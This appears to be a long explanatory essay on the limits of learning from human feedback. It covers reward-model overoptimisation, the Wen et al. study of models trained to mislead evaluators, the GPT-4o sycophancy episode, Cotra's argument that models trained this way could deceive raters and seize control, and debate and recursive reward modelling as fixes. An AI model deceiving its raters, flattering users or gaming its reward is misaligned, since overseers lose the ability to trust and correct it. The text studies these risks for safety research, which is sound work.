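To see what the first formula predicts, take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and suppose the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of distance. (Real proxy scores rose in something close to a straight line.)

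| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives no higher true reward than choosing from 6, but the proxy score is three times as high, so anyone who tracked only the proxy would think training was going well.

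Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

One question from the experiment shows these errors: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Single questions don't follow the smooth curve, which is an average over many. The gold model, which stood in for the truth in this experiment, was also sometimes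 wrong, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

Random errors in the proxy explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score. If the errors vary as much as the true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, the true reward rises only half as much as the proxy score. But errors like these can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues thought the fall came mostly from answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

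Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true reward at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so a larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any faster. The drift penalty worked only as a way of stopping early and did not raise the true reward at any given distance, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

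They also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training, which Christiano and colleagues had done from the start. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra reward of βd ln k, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which nobody had checked.

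The experiments used GPT-3 models, and the largest proxy reward model had 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues said that these models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for models that were.

### How far more labels go

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in direct preference optimization and similar newer methods. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. A correction for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

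Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the result depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified case, in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Δ is the gain in true reward over the starting model, σ is how much answers vary in quality, and K is the divergence the developer allows. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the prompt. The limit on Δ holds however the developer uses the comparisons. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and allowing a divergence above about 5.3 can't raise that limit. A million comparisons, a hundred times as many, raise it by a little over a third, to 4.5σ.

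They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of M. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted badly. The pattern held when they added random noise that changed about a third of the labels.

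The noise was random, so its errors averaged out. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences, so their results apply to a rater who is right on average, and even for that rater the returns to more labels fall quickly. Developers can also combine several reward models, so that an answer must exploit flaws in all of them to earn an undeserved high score. A 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others found that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

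### When the person misjudges the output

Gao and colleagues named this second problem as the main limitation of their work, since their gold model's labels were correct by definition. People's labels may be wrong, and some may not express a settled opinion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between pieces of text, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from human feedback data and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was systematic, so a larger sample of such raters would not remove the error.

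The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy at picking the preferred answer, may not reveal the problem either. Wu deliberately corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal fell by half once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but accuracy hardly changed.

The safety worry is that a policy could learn to cause these misjudgments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model fitted either to people's judgments of such arguments or to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. The researchers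 had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

Thirty-five hired evaluators had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 hired students had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for being right and did not know which version of the model they were checking.

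| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

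Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models with the correct answers as the reward, accuracy went up and the models misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

But there are doubts about whether the training was realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reported major bugs that made the models unusually prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, ran it again, and found no evidence for the original claim. In the LessWrong version of the critique, they say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They also call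 their own evidence "not comprehensive" in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*

The study shows that training can make models better at persuading people than at being right, at least when the reward is bad enough. It is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The evaluators were also weak judges from the start. They were wrong about 40% of the time on two-option questions, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

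### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a related mistake on 25 April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

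The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 1.0. The honest answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but the flattering one scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.6, when the two signals are averaged.

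Before the release, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But the company's offline tests missed the problem, and users in trials liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

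This failure came from human misjudgment, not a shortage of labels. Users' thumbs-up ratings were sincere, but users were rating single replies, not the effect of weeks of agreement. The episode also counts against the most pessimistic reading of human feedback, because another reward signal had been holding the flattery back and users complained within days. But users could see the flattery, whereas they might have missed a subtle error in a long piece of research.

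### Cotra's argument for takeover

Cotra's 2022 post extended this worry to systems that are much more capable than their raters. She imagined a company racing to train one model on human feedback across a very wide range of difficult tasks, with only the obvious safety measures. Her reasoning can be set out in five premises:

1. The training produces a model that can make long-term plans and do original work.
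2. To do this well, the model has to understand people, and it comes to understand its own training too, including what raters can and can't check.
3. Raters make systematic mistakes, so in some cases deceiving them earns a higher rating than honesty does.
4. Training strengthens whatever earns high ratings, so it favours a model that manages what raters see over one that is always honest.
5. Once people rely on many copies of such a model and can no longer check or correct them, the model can get more of what it wants by taking control than by continuing to please its raters.

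The fourth premise doesn't require deception to improve ratings often. If an honest model and a manipulative one behave the same way on 99 tasks out of 100, and the manipulative one gets a better rating on the last, it scores higher overall. Cotra called this behaviour "playing the training game". She expected that punishing the deception people caught would mostly teach the model to be more careful about when it deceived them.

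The studies of raters support the third premise, and the GPT-4o update is a mild example of the fourth. The fifth requires much more. A model that flatters users because flattery earned a reward need not have any plan, or any goal that lasts beyond the conversation. Cotra argued that the model's particular goal doesn't matter much, because control would help with almost any goal, including getting high ratings. This argument still assumes that the model pursues some goal over a long period.

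Christiano agreed that such a failure was plausible but thought people predicted it too confidently. His first reply was that nearly all the arguments apply to systems above human level, and nobody knows how far above that level the failure would begin. If it begins well above, slightly superhuman systems could help people find better ways to supervise their successors, but if it begins earlier, people would already depend on systems that mislead them.

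Christiano's second reply was about simple countermeasures, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it on them, or using AI systems to help people give better feedback. Cotra's conclusion was explicitly about what would happen without specific countermeasures, so the two disagreed less than it might seem. But she expected the obvious measures to fail because they train the model on what people can detect. Wen and colleagues found some support for this pessimism when they tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. The doubts about how they trained those models apply here too.

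Christiano also thought that whether deceptive alignment would appear despite such measures was an open empirical question. He thought the existing arguments could make it plausible but could not justify putting the chance at 90% instead of 50%. Even a 50% chance would be a good reason not to rely on plain human feedback, so his reply better supports building systems with known weaknesses and studying what they do. For example, researchers could train a model on feedback from weak raters, then have stronger raters check its work, so that the behaviour people fear would appear where someone could recognise it.

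### What this means for the comparison with automated rewards

In online discussions among alignment researchers, supporters of human feedback made the more limited claim that its rewards can withstand more optimisation before something goes wrong than earlier reward functions could. By earlier reward functions they meant game scores and hand-written formulas, which worked mainly in settings too simple for an agent to do much damage.

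Critics answered that a person rewarding behaviour they like is about the oldest idea in reinforcement learning, and resembles how people train animals. They said the method leaves the difficult part, deciding what deserves a reward, to contractors who think about each output for a few minutes. They also thought it made the central problem worse, because it directly rewards deceiving the rater. One researcher objected that most contractors for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, had degrees, followed a 17-page manual and spent about ten minutes on each comparison, with citations to check. The main critic conceded that his description had been careless but did not think ten minutes changed the basic problem.

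The evidence supports the supporters' claim for only some kinds of automated reward. Human feedback withstands more optimisation than a crude formula for a goal that nobody can define precisely, but less than a checker that has the right answer. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model withstood more optimisation than ROUGE, but DeepSeek trained with its preference rewards for far fewer steps than with its rule-based checkers.

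It is harder to notice when a policy exploits human judgement than when it exploits a game score or a reward model, which usually produces something that looks wrong to a person. A policy that exploits a person's blind spot produces something that looks right to them, and the developers who inspect it may have the same blind spot. Policies can cheat checkable rewards too, but those rewards don't directly favour persuasion.

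Even a perfect checker of answers would not reward good explanations. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a question-answering model only for correct answers, it chose them more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing because nothing rewarded it for explaining well. People who want to understand an answer still need some way to judge the explanation, and persuasive but wrong explanations can again sway that judgment.

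Supporters and critics agreed that human feedback can withstand some optimisation, and supporters expected better feedback and debate to increase the amount. They disagreed about whether it would come close to what people need to hand over most alignment research to AI. If Aouad and colleagues are right, buying more labels of the same quality is a slow way to get there. Improving each judgment, by giving raters more time or better help, has more potential and, unlike buying more labels, can correct a mistake the raters all share.

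## How debate and recursive reward modelling build on human feedback

Debate and recursive reward modelling both try to get better verdicts out of a judge, by having AI systems point out things the judge would otherwise miss. Cotra's second reason for working on RLHF was that it had to work before researchers could test schemes like these. The reasoning goes like this:

1. In both schemes, the training signal comes from a judge's verdict.
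2. A careful verdict takes a person a long time, and reinforcement learning needs a huge number of rewards.
3. Developers therefore have to learn a reward from a small number of verdicts and train the policy against it.
4. RLHF does this, so a developer who can't get RLHF to work can't train a policy with either scheme.

DeepSeek's program marked about 5.3 million answers while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If a person spent ten minutes reading a debate about each answer, the job would take about 880,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 400 people. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a model to predict the verdicts instead, as Christiano and colleagues had done for Atari games. They thought judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor could be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data. A developer could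 check how well the predictor matched a person by showing both the same debate.

### Recursive reward modelling

Some work is too technical or too long for a person to evaluate alone, and some has effects that only appear years later. Jan Leike and others, mostly at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling for these cases in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It has four steps:

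1. Train a first agent with ordinary reward modelling, on a task that people can judge by themselves.
2. Use that agent to help people evaluate a second agent, which does something harder. The first agent might summarise the second one's work, look up background information, or solve a small part of the problem that the person has set aside for it.
3. Fit a reward model to the judgments people make with this help, and train the second agent against it.
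4. Use the second agent to help people evaluate a third, and so on.

Suppose developers want an agent to write fantasy novels. They would have to read whole books to rate its drafts, so AI assistants would summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop, and check the spelling and grammar. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they could tell whether an assistant had done one well. Developers could then train the assistants with plain human feedback and use their reports to rate the novels.

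Step 1 of recursive reward modelling uses only ordinary human feedback, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, also describes it that way. Later steps repeat the same loop of human judgments, a reward model and reinforcement learning, but people get help before they give a rating.

Leike later gave a simpler example to a reader who thought the agent in training had to break up its own task. One system proposes a plan, and another names the plan's largest weakness. A person decides whether it is a weakness and how serious it is, then accepts or rejects the plan. In the simplest version, the planner wins if the person accepts the plan, and otherwise the critic wins. This gives the planner a reason to avoid serious weaknesses and the critic a reason to look for them. Leike noted the similarity to debate, but expected the person to be more closely involved and to give finer ratings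 than yes or no.

The scheme assumes that a reward model can learn what the user intends and that judging a result is easier than producing it. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, but checking usually becomes easier if the agent also has to explain its answer.

People must also divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. If no assistant evaluates a novel's dialogue, training can push the dialogue in any direction, including a bad one. Leike and his co-authors suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the first had missed.

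The researchers left open whether errors build up from level to level. If, as a made-up example, each level spoiled 3% of the verdicts that would otherwise have been right, and nothing corrected them, about 14% of the verdicts would be wrong after five levels. They hoped that using several assistants at once, or training agents to look for mistakes, would make errors shrink instead. Whether errors build up matters more at higher levels, because the person does less of the evaluation and relies more on assistants.

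### Debate

In debate, the help comes from an opponent. Irving and colleagues described the simplest version as a game:

1. Two agents see the same question, and each gives an answer. They are free to give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
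4. Each agent trains to win, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

For example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the person's mind. It never covers the beaches, or the weather in Alaska in summer, because each debater raises the point most likely to decide the matter. Once training is over, a developer can ask the model for its answer without a debate.

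Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that's true, a debater does best by giving an answer that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where the claim is true.

Irving and colleagues also worked out which questions a limited judge could settle if both debaters played perfectly. Their judge was a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning roughly that longer questions don't make it hopelessly slow. Such a judge can answer the class of questions known as P without help. If someone else proposes an answer with supporting evidence and the judge only has to check it, the class grows to NP. They compared this with ordinary human feedback, where a policy can find a backflip that no person could have programmed but anyone can recognise. A debate of many rounds extends the class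 to PSPACE, which covers every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. This includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 170 and the judge has no time to count them. The rules make her say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to add up a few figures and check whether that number is prime. For a trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

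The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who answers the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to come close. But it explains why they were hopeful, because under these assumptions honesty is the winning strategy even when the judge could never have answered the original question alone.

The table shows which parts of the two schemes come from plain human feedback.

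| | Plain human feedback | Recursive reward modelling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | One system's outputs | Outputs, plus an assistant's report | Two answers, with arguments for and against |
| What else learns from verdicts | Nothing | The assistant | The opponent, often a copy of the same model |
| How verdicts become rewards | Reward model | Reward model | Reward model |
| How the policy learns | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

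Only the first two rows differ, which makes this the strongest case for Cotra's second reason. That reason applies less well to iterated amplification, a closely related scheme that Christiano and others proposed. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. The easiest versions do this by imitation, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so they need much less from RLHF. Cotra's other example, training models so that people can understand their inner workings, would need RLHF only if the reward included people's judgments of how well they understood the model.

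### The first steps researchers built

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI's alignment team, applied the idea of helping raters to whole novels. It used versions of GPT-3 that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, a few pages of a book. A program cut each book into passages for the model to summarise, then joined the summaries and had the model summarise those, repeating this until a single summary covered the whole book. Raters judged the higher-level summaries by reading the lower-level ones instead of the book. The researchers estimated that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if raters had needed to read whole books.

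The rest of the training, including the reward model and the drift penalty, followed the method Stiennon and colleagues had used for Reddit posts. The team got RLHF working on short texts first and then reused it for a harder task, which fits Cotra's argument.

The models' book summaries were sensible but rarely good. They matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. The best human summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* followed him from a Hawaiian high school to the White House. The best one from the model trained with reinforcement learning started with his election in 2008 and left out his earlier life. The best one from a model trained only to imitate people went off topic and described a woman called Laura who had cancer.

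Wu and colleagues also saw mistakes and changes at one level affect the next. As the model improved, its lower-level summaries changed, so the text it had to summarise higher up no longer resembled what it had trained on. The problem was worse near the top. Extra training on the original passages generally improved the summaries one level up, which suggests that fixing the bottom levels helps the rest, although the researchers did not measure this systematically. The task was also easier to divide than most work, since a program could do it by cutting up the text.

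The next step was closer to the example Leike used to illustrate the plan and its weakness. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write summaries on a given topic and to criticise them. In one case, a model was asked about the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. Its summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft.

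People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people working alone. In summaries that people had written to be misleading, raters who saw critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, even though their work was harder to criticise. If that trend continued, a critic could keep up with the model it criticises.

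Saunders and colleagues asked their models whether a summary contained a flaw, and separately asked them to describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that larger models were better at describing the flaws they could detect. This is a problem for both debate and recursive reward modelling, because a judge has very little to check if an assistant can tell that something is wrong but can't say what it is. The study also counted flaws and did not test whether people's final ratings became more accurate.

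These models learned to write critiques by imitating people, without reinforcement learning. So one of the main steps towards debate did not need RLHF, though the researchers described that step as a way to improve human feedback.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered programs. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew what a good critique should find. Ranking was still difficult, since one critique might identify a serious bug but also invent another, while a second might make two trivial complaints and no mistakes. The researchers therefore asked separately how thorough each critique was and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicking. These are the same kinds of comparison that RLHF uses, applied to critiques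 instead of answers.

### Whether bad judges can train good helpers

Critics say these schemes are circular. If the problem with plain human feedback is that people judge badly, people will also judge badly whether an assistant is helping them, and developers have no other signal to train the assistant on. Intensive training will lead a policy to the cases in which people are easiest to fool. One critic argued that, for the schemes to work, preventing deception would have to be easier than deceiving in nearly every case, and that the long contest between deceivers and those who expose them suggests it isn't.

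Supporters can reply that the judge has an easier question to answer under these schemes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system submits a large change to a company's software. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing through it, and the argument narrows to one step, then to whether a library behaves as its documentation says, then to which version of the library the company runs. The judge could not have reviewed the whole change, but can look up the version number.

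Debate and recursive reward modelling only need people to judge small questions well enough, but they fail if people can't. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If a judge starts out believing something false, the argument against it may depend on facts that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, giving more weight to better ones, or teaching people to judge. They also imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, where the judge can check each step but doesn't know what most of the words mean, and expected the example to make readers uneasy.

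Tests with planted bugs and misleading summaries give a better answer to the charge of circularity. Researchers know what the flaw is, so they can measure whether an assistant helps people find it, whatever those people think of the assistant. They can't do this for work that nobody knows how to check, so they would still have to assume that an assistant which helps in the tests also helps with such work.

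Leike, who had alignment research in mind, separated two claims that critics and supporters often treat as one. The stronger claim is that people can reliably tell good work from bad without help. He thought this was probably false, but said that if it were true, plain human feedback might be enough for a first useful system. The weaker claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating such work than at producing it. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim, though less so for philosophy. He could easily imagine an AI system writing a charismatic manifesto that persuaded people and was very hard to refute, whereas a false claim about mathematics or data is easier to expose. The objection therefore seems strongest for questions that don't break down into anything a person can look up or test.

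### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate would have another problem even if the judge never made a mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the lie. The problem had appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. To support her claim, Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If he picks a range at random and she divides it into ten again, his chance of still examining a false claim falls to a tenth with each round,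 reaching about one in a million after six.

An earlier proposal avoided this by making debaters write out the whole argument, including every detail a person might want to check. That gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge looks at only a small part of the argument.

The answer from Brown-Cohen and colleagues was to let Bob say how uncertain he is. Their protocol has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob:

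1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer being yes.
2. Alice divides her argument into a few smaller claims. Bob gives probabilities for those, including how likely different combinations of them are to be true.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right, and chooses one of the smaller claims to examine next.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly.

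Alice's reward in each round is proportional to

$$a\,(v - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. In the last round, $v$ is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, a random draw from Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims takes the place of that verdict. Alice sets $a$ to 1 if she thinks Bob's figure was too low, −1 if she thinks it was too high, and 0 if she thinks it was about right. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers, and later rounds count for more.

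In the prime number example, suppose that only one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that the person judges a range after one round. Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he doesn't know which. This fits his view that the number isn't prime, and gives each claim a 90% probability of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the flaw is, which the obfuscation prevents.

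Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can limit a dishonest prover's average winnings in this way with computing power comparable to hers. But an honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't turn into a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

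For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being overturned. A proof with 100 necessary steps is much more fragile. Bob can say that one unknown step is false, which lowers the probability that each step is true by only one percentage point but is enough to reject the whole proof, so ρ is 100. If an honest prover has only an argument like that, the protocol rejects it, because it can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested sending mathematical claims to a proof checker and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

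Stability also affects how much training is needed. With ten subclaims and six rounds, Bob's random search caught the lie once in a million debates. If the argument has a ρ of 4, the new protocol needs roughly 4⁶ (about 4,000) debates before the reward is informative. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor that grows from about 500 with three subclaims per round to about a billion with ten, so the protocol is practical only if each claim breaks into very few parts.

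An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the researchers found and fixed. The corrected version, from July 2026, is still a mathematical result about average rewards, and the researchers left open how best to apply it to language models. It also assumes that the person in the last round judges correctly, though the researchers listed systematic human errors among the problems still to solve.

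Leike was surprised that obfuscated arguments had discouraged so many people. He had never seen a good reason to think debate or recursive reward modelling would work for systems of unlimited ability, and he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle for a while on the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research.

### Whether the judge has to be a person

Most experiments on debate now use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. This changes Cotra's argument considerably. A model's verdict costs very little, so developers can use it directly as the reward, as Lee and colleagues did with summaries, instead of learning a reward from a few expensive verdicts. Training debaters then requires only reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts, and developers who train on checkable rewards already use similar algorithms. An AI company that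 had never collected a human rating could probably train debaters today, which was much less plausible when Cotra wrote in 2022.

Researchers could study parts of debate without RLHF in 2018. Irving and colleagues' first experiment used a small image classifier as the judge and a search program to choose the debaters' moves, with no human ratings. They also built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. In informal games, they found lying extremely difficult. Games like this can show whether people are good judges without anyone training a model. Researchers need RLHF when they want to train AI debaters on people's verdicts.

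Weak language models also held debate back. Irving and colleagues postponed debates in ordinary language because models of the time couldn't converse well enough. Years later, Leike said that models had still not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. Getting RLHF to work was one of several obstacles, and by his account others remained after it worked.

The schemes still fit the kind of training that RLHF established. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan (Shah et al.) favours measures that developers can add to their existing training methods, partly because the group thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Its approach to misalignment is to improve oversight first, then use that oversight to train the model.

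Using a model as the judge doesn't show how well people can judge debates. If the model learned from people's verdicts on debates, as Irving and colleagues proposed, it will pass their mistakes on to the debaters. Otherwise, the debaters learn what convinces a model, and researchers still need people, or questions with known answers, to check whether the winning answers are true.

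## What makes human feedback a fair baseline

Debate costs more than plain human feedback because it needs extra models and a judge who reads their arguments. A developer has reason to use it only if it does better than human feedback, the method already in use. Cotra's third reason for working on human feedback was that researchers need a decent version of it to compare new schemes against. A new scheme could beat plain GPT-3 as easily as InstructGPT did and still be worse than ordinary human feedback.

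### Equal cost

In a fair comparison, human feedback and the alignment scheme tested against it start from the same model and get the same human hours, computing power and tuning effort, and researchers stop training each one at a comparable point. Otherwise any difference in results may come from unequal conditions.

A fair comparison between human feedback and another scheme has to account for human time, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a rater takes two minutes to compare two answers and ten minutes to read a debate and pick a winner. In a hundred hours, raters can make 3,000 comparisons or judge 600 debates. If the researchers collect 3,000 of each, debate gets five times as much human time. If they spend the same time on both, debate may get too few verdicts to train a reward model, since Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000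 comparisons. The researchers could also spend the extra time on improving the baseline's comparisons. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 produced much more useful comparisons when they had search engines and AI assistants, so a scheme that beats hurried raters may not beat raters who get the same time and help.

The baseline could also use as much computing power as debate by writing more answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cite a 2023 study by Huang and others of a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question to improve their own answers. These discussions did no better than a majority vote among the same number of separate answers. For the same reason, Elasky and colleagues ran preliminary tests that added a second, independent model to their baseline. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024),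 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, limited every transcript to 900 words, whether one model was arguing or two, partly because model judges favour longer arguments.

Researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the one they hope to beat. But the bias can also favor the baseline. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their model judges had less practice at judging debates because developers train models mostly to answer questions directly.

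The stopping point matters because true quality can rise and then fall during training, as Gao and colleagues found. After the same number of steps, one policy may be near its peak and the other well past it. Stopping each at its own peak might be fairer, but researchers can find the peak only by checking against correct answers, which they wouldn't have for the work these schemes are meant for.

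The method developers would otherwise use has also changed since 2022, as companies now rely more on AI judges and checkable rewards. Plain human feedback is still the right comparison for a scheme that uses human judges, but the closest alternative to a scheme with a model judge is AI feedback.

### Scoring work that nobody can check

Debate and similar schemes are meant for work that people can't evaluate well, so people can't easily tell whether the schemes have succeeded. If raters simply compared the two models, they might favour the more convincing one over the more accurate one, as Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest.

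Cotra raised this problem in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. She asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had gotten it.

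Ajeya Cotra suggested sandwiching, which means choosing a task where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, researchers could first train a model to write short programs using feedback from expert software engineers. Then they would try to match that result using only people who can't code, who might ask the model to explain itself or divide the problem among themselves. Translation between English and French could work the same way, using people who are fluent in English but barely know French. The less capable group works without help from the experts, who only score the result.

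Cotra thought Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries had done an easier version of this, in which raters could still judge the results without help. She thought more human feedback projects like it would be worthwhile until models were strong enough for a harder test.

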